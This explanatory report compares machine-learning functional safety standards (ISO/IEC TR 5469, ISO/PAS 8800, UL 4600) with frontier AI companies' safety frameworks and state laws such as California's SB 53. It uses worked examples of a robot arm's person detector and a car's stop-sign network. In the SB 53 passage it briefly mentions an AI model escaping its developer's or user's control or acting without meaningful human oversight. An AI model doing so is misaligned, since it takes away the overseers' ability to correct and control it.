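# How functional safety standards for machine learning and frontier AI frameworks define safety

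## The two families of documents and the words they share

Functional safety standards and frontier AI frameworks are two families of documents that developers use to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The standards come from an older engineering discipline that deals with the protective systems in vehicles, factories, process plants and medical equipment. Standards bodies have extended it to machine learning in recent years. The frameworks are newer, and the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models each write their own. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. People working with either family may conclude that a system is "safe", but they mean different things by the word.

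A carmaker's engineers might declare that a pedestrian detector, a neural network that reads camera images and triggers the brakes, is safe. They mean that the chance of the car hitting someone, weighed together with the injuries that would result, is low enough to accept, not that the chance is zero. Their judgment applies to this detector in this car, on the roads and at the speeds they designed it for.

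When a company places a new chatbot below the bioweapons threshold in its framework, the company means that in its tests the chatbot gave less help towards a biological weapon than the amount at which it has promised stronger protection. Nobody has estimated how many people the chatbot will hurt. It may still tell a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and that would not change the finding. If another manufacturer puts the same detector into a lorry with a longer stopping distance, the engineers have to start their safety argument again, whereas the finding about the chatbot mostly still applies when someone builds a product on the model.

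### Harm, hazard, risk and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a convenient source for the engineers' vocabulary. It is a technical report on AI in safety functions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reproduces it unchanged. The report takes its core definitions from part 4 of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Harm covers injuries to people's bodies, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is an "event that may result in harm". Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and safety is "freedom from risk which is not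 tolerable".

In the car with the pedestrian detector, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. The hazardous event is that failure on a street where someone is crossing, and the harm is the injury. To estimate the risk, an engineer needs to know how often the event leads to injury and how bad the injury is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian is in a car's path 100 times a year, that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the driver brakes in time after nine out of ten misses. Each car would then hit someone about once in 100 years, and a fleet of 100,000 would hit about 1,000 people a year.

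Whether that is tolerable depends on more than the arithmetic. TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept "in a given context", based on the current state of the art. The same figures might therefore be tolerable today but not in ten years, once better detectors exist. The definition also doesn't specify who must accept the risk, which matters a lot when the people at risk are pedestrians rather than the car's buyers.

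TR 5469 also lists a second definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from the management standard ISO 31000. Under that definition, a late product launch is a risk. TR 5469 uses only the definition about harm, but a company's risk management policy may well use the broader one.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that "depends on the correct functioning" of electrical, electronic or programmable safety systems and of "other risk reduction measures". These systems perform safety functions, each of which brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in response to a specific hazardous event. A robot arm's safety functions might include stopping when a person comes within reach, but not moving boxes efficiently.

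To see where functional safety fits, it helps to follow the order in which engineers reduce risk. They first identify the sources of harm and evaluate the risks, both for the intended use and for misuse that they can reasonably foresee. Then they reduce the risks until what remains is tolerable, repeating the assessment as they go. TR 5469 gives three steps for the reduction, in order of priority, which a robot arm in a factory can illustrate:

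1. Inherently safe design. The designer makes the arm too light and slow to break a bone.
2. Guards and protective devices. A laser scanner watches the floor and cuts the power when someone steps too close.
3. Information for end users. The manual and a label on the machine warn people to keep clear.

Functional safety belongs to the second step because only that step relies on a device acting at the right moment. In the first step, a light, slow arm protects people without anything having to switch on, and in the third, a label depends on people reading and following it. The scanner in the second step has to detect the worker and stop the arm every time, and if it fails, it gives the worker no protection. TR 5469 covers only AI used in this second step.

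### The parent standards and their extensions to machine learning

IEC 61508 covers safety systems across industry that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology, and it grades their safety functions by how often they may fail. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun, or when the specification omits people on scooters. Both automotive standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*), which corresponds to tolerable risk in IEC 61508.

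Machine learning fits awkwardly into this tradition. When safety functions were pure hardware, engineers worried mainly about parts failing at random. Software introduced design mistakes that are repeated in every copy. Engineers learned to deal with these by writing a precise specification and checking the program against it. But a neural network gets its behaviour from data, often with no complete specification to check against. According to TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, although ISO 21448 has some material on machine learning.

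Three documents address the gap. TR 5469 classifies an AI component by how the system uses it and by how far existing methods can assure its safety. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI elements in series production cars, mainly machine learning, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue for the absence of unreasonable risk. UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. Its central requirement is a safety case, which the publisher's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

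### Frontier models and the frameworks for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a threshold that is easier to check. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is a rough proxy for capability, since a developer who finds a more efficient way to train could reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

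A frontier framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Safeguards here include training a model to refuse requests, monitoring its users, limiting access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still reach the public if the developer judges the safeguards strong enough. A developer also doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,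 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*).

The frameworks deliberately cover few dangers. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, defends this choice. It says that many developers have other policies for a broad spectrum of AI risks, and that the frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale ones. It considers a danger suitable for a framework if the model adds something that existing tools do not, the effects on public safety could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. The frameworks therefore intentionally leave out harms as small in scale as a car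 hitting one pedestrian. Deciding how much risk to accept from the dangers they do cover is harder. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk and for tying a capability to it, so the risk a company accepts is often only implicit in the response it chooses.

A few companies had frameworks before 2024. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable"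 unless adequately mitigated. In the most extreme case, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Bengio and colleagues count at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025. Ten of the twelve they list were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, are not on the list. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' documents and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times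 the median.

### Who checks, and what follows from a breach

The documents differ in standing more than their similar vocabulary would lead a reader to expect.

| Document | Standing | Who writes it | Who checks compliance | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Technical report: information and guidance, no requirements | Experts in an ISO and IEC committee | Nobody, since there is nothing to comply with | Nothing |
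| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Publicly available specification: voluntary, and quicker to issue than a full standard; already due for revision | ISO's committee for road vehicles | The manufacturer, or an assessor that it or a customer hires | No penalty of its own; a customer may refuse the part |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Voluntary consensus standard | UL Standards & Engagement, with experts from industry, regulators, insurers and universities | The developer and independent assessors | No penalty of its own; the developer cannot claim conformance |
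| Frontier framework | Company policy | The developer | Chiefly the developer; some laws now add outside enforcement | Damage to reputation; in California, a civil penalty for large developers |

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand a recall when a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, whether or not its maker followed the voluntary engineering standards. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving automation system that was recalled because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour.

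California has instead made frontier developers' own policies enforceable. Senate Bill No. 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework for "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

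The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A developer that doesn't follow its current framework breaks the law, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. One provision connects the two families directly by requiring the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 prescribes no particular standard, so a developer could meet this duty without adopting anything from functional safety.

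*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the California approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may go further. In November, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state had recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

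Congress could still displace some of this. No comprehensive federal law existed in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

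In the European Union the duty is less direct. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not mention a framework. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to write one. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that does not sign has to show by some other means that it complies with the Act.

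## Classifying an AI component under ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 is non-binding guidance that helps engineers decide whether they can use an AI component in a safety function and, if so, what they would have to show. In clause 6 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the engineer rates the component's role in the product (its usage level) and how far existing methods can assure its safety (its technology class). A table combines the two ratings, and clause 7 describes how to derive criteria for accepting the component.

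In this version of the factory robot arm example, cameras film the floor and a neural network detects from their images whether someone is so close that the arm must stop.

### Usage levels

The levels run from A1 to D. The robot examples below are illustrations, though TR 5469 itself gives diagnostics as an example of level A2 and, for level C, a change in how often the safety system must act.

| Level | What the AI does | Example at the robot arm |
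|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The network sees a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make decisions automatically | A network checks the safety scanner for a dirty lens and reports it |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the code that decides when to stop |
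| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI planner chooses the arm's path, and so how often the scanner must stop it |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two | An AI program on another computer counts finished parts |

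The level depends on how the designers use the software, so the same network can have different levels in different products. If the network alone stops the arm, its level is A1. If an ordinary laser scanner already makes the risk tolerable and the designers add the network to stop the arm a little earlier, TR 5469 puts the network at level C, because it clearly reduces risk further and its failure would not make the risk unacceptable. Designers who cannot produce the evidence for A1 can therefore redesign the product so that the network is at level C.

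The boundaries leave room for judgment. A dirty-lens check might be one of many minor diagnostics, or it might be the only way to detect that the scanner is blind. TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnostic function, but it gives no rule for deciding when.

### Technology classes and the table

A technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional methods that give it the properties it needs. It is in Class III if even adding other known methods to the existing standards would not be enough.

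One component can contain elements of different classes. In TR 5469's example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations are in Class I because engineers can review them like any other software. The deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III. Engineers can also treat a learned model as Class I if it is simple enough to analyse and verify after training, but most neural networks are too complex for this.

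| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts plus an "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate set of properties and methods known at the time of publication |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same | Same |

The Class III entry means that an engineer has no recognised way to argue that the component reduces risk enough. It is not a ban, because TR 5469 contains no requirements. A frontier model that controlled the stop would probably be Class III. Moving it from level A1 to level C would not help, since both have the same entry. The designers would have to separate it completely from the safety function, which would bring it to level D. For this, TR 5469 suggests a sandbox or a hypervisor, which keep programs on one computer from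 interfering with each other.

The table has the same entries for all five levels from A1 to C, so an engineer can't determine from it alone how the evidence for A1 should differ from the evidence for B2. According to a footnote, engineers should derive the appropriate requirements for each level from existing standards and from the literature that TR 5469 reviews in its later clauses.

Class II is also somewhat circular. A network belongs there if suitable additional methods exist, and the people judging their suitability may be the ones who want to use the network. In both of its worked examples, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot's protective stop, TR 5469 puts the network at A1 and in Class II because it can list methods for each property the network needs. Neither example had to show that the methods had worked.

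Another footnote limits levels A1 to C to AI that learns only during development. A network that kept learning after deployment would gradually diverge from the version engineers had tested, and the table allows this only at level D.

### From training data to acceptance criteria

For technologies that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 uses what it calls the three-stage realization principle. It divides an AI system into the acquisition of data, the learning of knowledge from those data and from human experts, and the processing that produces outputs. Engineers work through the same steps at each stage:

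1. They choose the properties that the stage needs, such as robustness to small changes in the images.
2. They break each property into topics, which are often questions about how to achieve or measure it.
3. They select methods that address each topic.
4. They set criteria for accepting the results, including numerical limits where possible.

In the warehouse robot example, cameras feed a network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software uses the result to build a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, signals the motor to stop. Only the network and its distance image need the new treatment, because existing standards cover the rest. One property they need is verifiability. At the output stage, this requires deciding what counts as a correct distance image, which range of inputs to evaluate and when to stop testing. The suggested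 criteria include performance measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the full data set.

The sequence measure probably matters most for the worker's safety. The robot may still stop in time if the network misses a person in one image and finds them in the next, but it may not if the network misses them for two seconds. TR 5469 gives no threshold for any of these measures, so the engineers have to work out how many wrong pixels are acceptable.

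They then combine the criteria into an overall argument that the system meets a risk criterion that doesn't depend on the technology. TR 5469 names four such criteria without explaining them. One is positive risk balance, which requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than what it replaces. The others are older and well known in railway engineering:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from Britain. The developer keeps reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
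- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes, which is older children. Railway engineers usually put this at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and let one technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000.
- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good") comes from France. A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems, although it may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

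### How rarely the safety function may fail

IEC 61508 turns a decision about how much risk is tolerable into a target for the safety function. If the function has to act at most once a year, the target is set as a probability that it fails on demand, meaning when it is needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the target is set as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The safety integrity levels (SILs) divide both measures into bands, each ten times stricter than the one before.

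| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on a demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose that people rarely enter the area around the arm, that without protection the arm would hit someone once every 10 years, and that one hit every 50,000 years is tolerable. Dividing the tolerable rate by the unprotected rate gives 0.0002, so the safety function may fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, which is in the SIL 3 band.

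The function must meet its specific failure target, not just fall within the SIL 3 band. A function that failed on 1 demand in 2,000 would be in that band, but the arm would hit people two and a half times as often as is tolerable. Other protection can relax the target. If a fence kept out nine in ten of the people who would otherwise be at risk, the function could fail on 1 demand in 500, and SIL 2 would be enough.

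The calculation depends on the tolerable figure, which can differ between risk criteria. If every collision were fatal and the same worker were always exposed, that worker's risk of death would be 2 in 100,000 a year, twice the MEM limit. If four workers shared the exposure equally, each would face a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, which is within the limit. ALARP could still require an extra sensor if it were cheap enough.

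On a busy factory floor, people may approach the arm many times a day, so the hourly column would apply. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, set one general level for their safety functions, SIL 2 or its equivalent. At SIL 2, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition varies the requirement by class of robot (unrelated to the technology classes in TR 5469).

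### What could count as evidence for the network

These figures fit hardware better than neural networks. Hardware parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. For design mistakes in software, IEC 61508 mostly relies on development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. A network's errors are more like design mistakes, since the same image normally produces the same error. Across thousands of varied images, however, the errors can look random enough to describe with a failure rate. TR 5469 calls this extension of the statistical treatment of hardware failures "a relatively novel approach".

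The approach is feasible for the worked example. If the network handled about 15,000 independent demands without a miss, the engineers could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 5,000. With one miss, they would need about 24,000 demands for the same confidence. The demands have to be independent, so 15,000 frames of one worker walking past the arm would count as roughly one demand.

SIL 2 on the busy floor is much harder to show by testing alone. Reaching the same level of confidence would take about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would need more than 340 years, and a thousand would need about four months. Retraining the network would weaken the evidence or restart the count.

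A network can meet its overall failure target and still be dangerous in rare situations. Suppose that 1 demand in 10,000 involves a worker lying on the floor, and that the network misses the worker every time. It could still meet the target of 1 failure in 5,000 demands, and a random test of 15,000 demands would include only one or two such cases. TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events in the test data in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Engineers would then have to correct for the extra cases before estimating how often the network fails in normal use.

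Clause 9 explains why testing alone can't close such gaps. One reason is that engineers cannot list every way a person might look to a camera, so they have no specification of individual requirements to check the network's behaviour against.

Engineers also can't add protections to a neural network one at a time. In ordinary software, they usually design the measure against each risk so that they can test it separately. But adding pictures of crouching workers to a network's training data may also change how well the network recognises people carrying boxes.

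Test coverage is limited too. The structure of ordinary software partly matches the structure of the problem it solves, and engineers can use both to design efficient tests. They can't use the numbers inside a trained network this way. Suppose a scene has ten features, such as lighting, clothing and posture, each with four possible values. Testing every combination would take more than a million scenes. For applications with moderately strict requirements, an annex to TR 5469 suggests covering every pair of values instead. A few dozen well-chosen scenes could cover all 720 pairs, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when three features have particular values.

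Finally, conditions change after testing. New lighting or a replacement camera may produce images unlike those in the training data, a problem TR 5469 calls data drift. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges the smallest acceptable distance between a machine and its operator. If the factory speeds up the machine, the old distance is no longer safe, even though the sensor readings look the same.

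TR 5469 begins with the hazard analysis. For each hazardous situation, engineers check whether the data include it and cover its reasonable variations, whether there are enough examples and they are diverse enough, and whether the network's output remains stable when the images vary slightly. In the example of the worker on the floor, the first check would reveal the missing data if the hazard analysis had included that case. If nobody had thought of it, even a large and carefully balanced data set might not include it.

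Engineers can simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage with real people, provided they check the simulator against reality. Physical tests can reveal what the simulator leaves out, such as delays in the hardware. Once the robot is in use, engineers can add new scenes to the tests based on reports of incidents and near misses.

### Supervision and redundancy

The engineers may still miss their target after better testing. Under TR 5469, an architecture that can tolerate a failure is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. Clause 10 describes three arrangements, which designers can combine: a simpler backup, a supervision function, and redundancy, in which several AI components check one another. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft that reserved redundancy for cases where neither of the other two was available. In the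 published version, the three are alternatives, and any one may be sufficient.

The robot arm's backup is simple because cutting the power usually leaves the arm in a safe state. Detecting when the backup is needed is harder. One monitor could compare incoming images with the training data and stop the arm if they differ too much, for example because steam has filled the room. Another could check the network's confidence in its answer. TR 5469 warns that networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the confidence score needs careful calibration. A very sensitive monitor would stop the arm whenever a shadow moved, and the workers might then try to disable it.

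A supervision function keeps the AI within safe limits. If an AI planner controls the arm, ordinary software can cap the arm's speed based on its distance from the nearest person. The planner can command any motion below the cap. If the limits are too simple and too tight, however, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter and provides no benefit. The limits must also account for the arm's momentum, since a fast arm needs time and distance to stop. For such cases, TR 5469 points to methods from control theory that identify a region the arm cannot leave under stated worst-case conditions.

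This arrangement helps less when the AI's job is to detect people. The supervisor has to know where people are before it can overrule the network, so it needs a reliable sensor of its own. If a laser scanner can detect people well enough, it can perform the safety function, and the network can move to level C. That design will often be easier to justify, but the safety function loses anything the network could detect and the scanner cannot.

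Human supervision doesn't always make an AI system safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know the road is icy and takes over because the automated system seems to be driving too cautiously.

How much redundancy helps depends on how independent the networks' misses are. Suppose two networks each miss 1 person in 100, and the arm stops if either detects someone. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 demands, which is better than the target of 1 in 5,000. But if the second network missed one in ten of the people the first missed, both would fail once in 1,000 demands, five times the target rate.

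The argument therefore depends on the networks being independent. TR 5469 recommends different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. But it also notes that images designed to fool one network often fool others with a different internal structure, which is a reason to doubt their independence. Two networks trained on the same pictures may have the same gaps, such as the worker on the floor. Engineers would have to test for shared failures directly, and they would need more tests the rarer those failures must be.

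### What TR 5469 leaves open and the plans for its successor

TR 5469 is only guidance, so an engineer can follow all of this advice without having met a requirement. An annex sorts methods by whether an application's requirements are low, middle or high. For robustness, the methods range from ordinary precautions during training to mathematical analysis of how far an input can change before the answer changes. But the annex doesn't match the three grades to SILs, so an engineer can't use it to determine which methods would give enough evidence for a target of 1 in 5,000.

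The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn part of this advice into requirements, which a technical specification can contain. It began as a single project, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which was to contain both requirements and guidance, but it is now planned in three parts.

Part 1 contains the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, it covers AI inside safety functions, non-AI functions that keep AI-controlled systems safe, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Developers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards that already apply to their product, so a robot maker would still need IEC 61508 or the robot standards.

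Part 2 contains guidance, and the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, says it will include details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. TR 5469 discusses attacks that trick a network with altered images, but it doesn't cover how to control malicious action arising from a cyber threat. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which may help because the two groups have long used words such as "validation" to mean different things.

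ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to its catalogue entry. A draft at this stage normally still has to pass another ballot before publication.

Once Part 1 is published, a developer will be able to claim conformity and an assessor to check the claim. The scopes of the three parts mention properties, methods and architectures, but not failure rates or SILs. A robot maker may therefore still have to work out how to turn a limit of 1 failure in 5,000 demands into a test the network must pass.

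## Arguing that machine learning in a road vehicle is safe under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the same problem as TR 5469, but only for road vehicles, and it contains requirements. A carmaker that claims conformity must carry out and document a series of activities, then use the documents to argue that the AI in the vehicle is safe enough.

In ISO/PAS 8800, "safe" means free from unreasonable risk, as it does in the older automotive standards. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. This sets no numerical limit on risk, and Koopman and Widen argue that driverless vehicles need a broader definition of safety. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the existing definition to dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by errors in the vehicle's AI. These errors may come from a fault or from the AI not being good enough at its task.

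### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

A self-driving car might run a stop sign because a memory fault corrupted the output of the network that detects signs. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions like this.

The car might also run the sign with every part working as designed, because the network never learned to recognise a stop sign half hidden by a branch. This is a functional insufficiency, a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers these insufficiencies and calls the circumstance that exposes one (here, the branch) a triggering condition. The two causes need different remedies. A second processor running the same network would protect against the memory fault but would still fail to detect the half-hidden sign.

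ISO 26262 grades malfunctions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Engineers rate the hazardous event on three scales: severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which the grade depends only on the sum of the three numbers.

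| Sum of the three ratings | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D (strictest) |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management, no ASIL) |

Engineers could rate a driverless car's failure to stop at a busy junction S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. A supervising driver who can normally brake in time would lower the controllability rating to C2 and the grade to ASIL C. As with SILs, a higher grade means stricter development methods for software, but ASIL D doesn't specify how often a network may overlook a sign.

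A low grade can also be misleading. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car might mistake an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offer the feature there. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, so the feature gets no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, however, the same severity and controllability ratings are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Engineers who considered only the ASIL result might do no safety work on the network that caused the mistake.

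ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It also applies the idea of functional insufficiency to products outside the scope of ISO 21448, which covers functions that need an awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of one such product, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

### From missed stop signs to requirements for the network

The AI safety lifecycle is the sequence of activities that turns safety requirements for the vehicle into a tested AI system and then monitors that system in use. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, goes through the main development stages once for a network that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Hawkins concentrates on functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work deals with hardware faults.

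The lifecycle starts with requirements that the AI developers receive from the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers analyze hazards and risks under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083. In the example, they arrive at a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. The developers convert it into a probability of missing any one sign. To use invented figures, a car that meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one in 100,000 miles may miss 1 sign in 50,000.

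Next, the developers define the input space, which is the range of inputs the AI system has to handle. One part of the definition describes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive, such as roads and weather. The other part describes the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. The developers add detail to both parts as they learn what affects the network. Software can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, and a rejected image can trigger a safe state for the vehicle.

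The car sees each sign in many frames of video, so it doesn't have to recognise the sign in all of them. Taking account of the frame rate, the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking, Hawkins sets three safety requirements:

- SR1: The network detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- SR2: Where there is no stop sign, the probability that the network correctly reports none is above 99% per frame.
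- SR3: The system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 exists because other drivers may run into a car that stops for no reason. SR3 helps the car tell which signs apply to it. A car that misjudged the position of a sign for traffic leaving the motorway might brake abruptly on the main carriageway.

Whether SR1 achieves the target depends on how the misses are distributed. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera taking ten frames a second would capture the sign about 60 times, and the network could miss three of those and still score 95%. If the misses are random, the car will practically always recognise the sign. But a network that recognises 19 signs in every frame and never recognises the twentieth also scores 95% across all frames. With 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles, that car would run 25 of them. This is a realistic worry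 because a sign behind a branch may stay hidden for most of the approach.

SR2 also relies on the rest of the system. A false detection in 1% of frames would mean one every ten seconds at that frame rate, so the decision software has to wait until several frames show the same detection.

The developers then refine these requirements into ones they can use for training and testing. Hawkins replaces all three with a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure for object detectors that runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many of the real signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how closely the boxes it draws match the signs. The match is the area the drawn and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Hawkins also requires the network to reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

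A score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the network recognises the sign in 90% of frames, and fewer false reports can offset missed signs in a single score. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their refined requirements, which in the example means showing that a network with the required score would also satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. Hawkins suggests calculating distances from the video images to relate the overlap of the boxes to the 1.2-metre limit, but reports no results from such a check.

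### Collecting the data

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write requirements for the data and trace each one to the safety requirements. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads, for a car that will drive in the United Kingdom. The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing.

| Data requirement | How the developers deal with it |
|---|---|
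| Images represent what the car's own camera will see | Another camera took them, but it has comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Images show only signs found on UK roads | They remove images of signs that UK roads don't have |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | They train the people who draw the boxes and check random samples |
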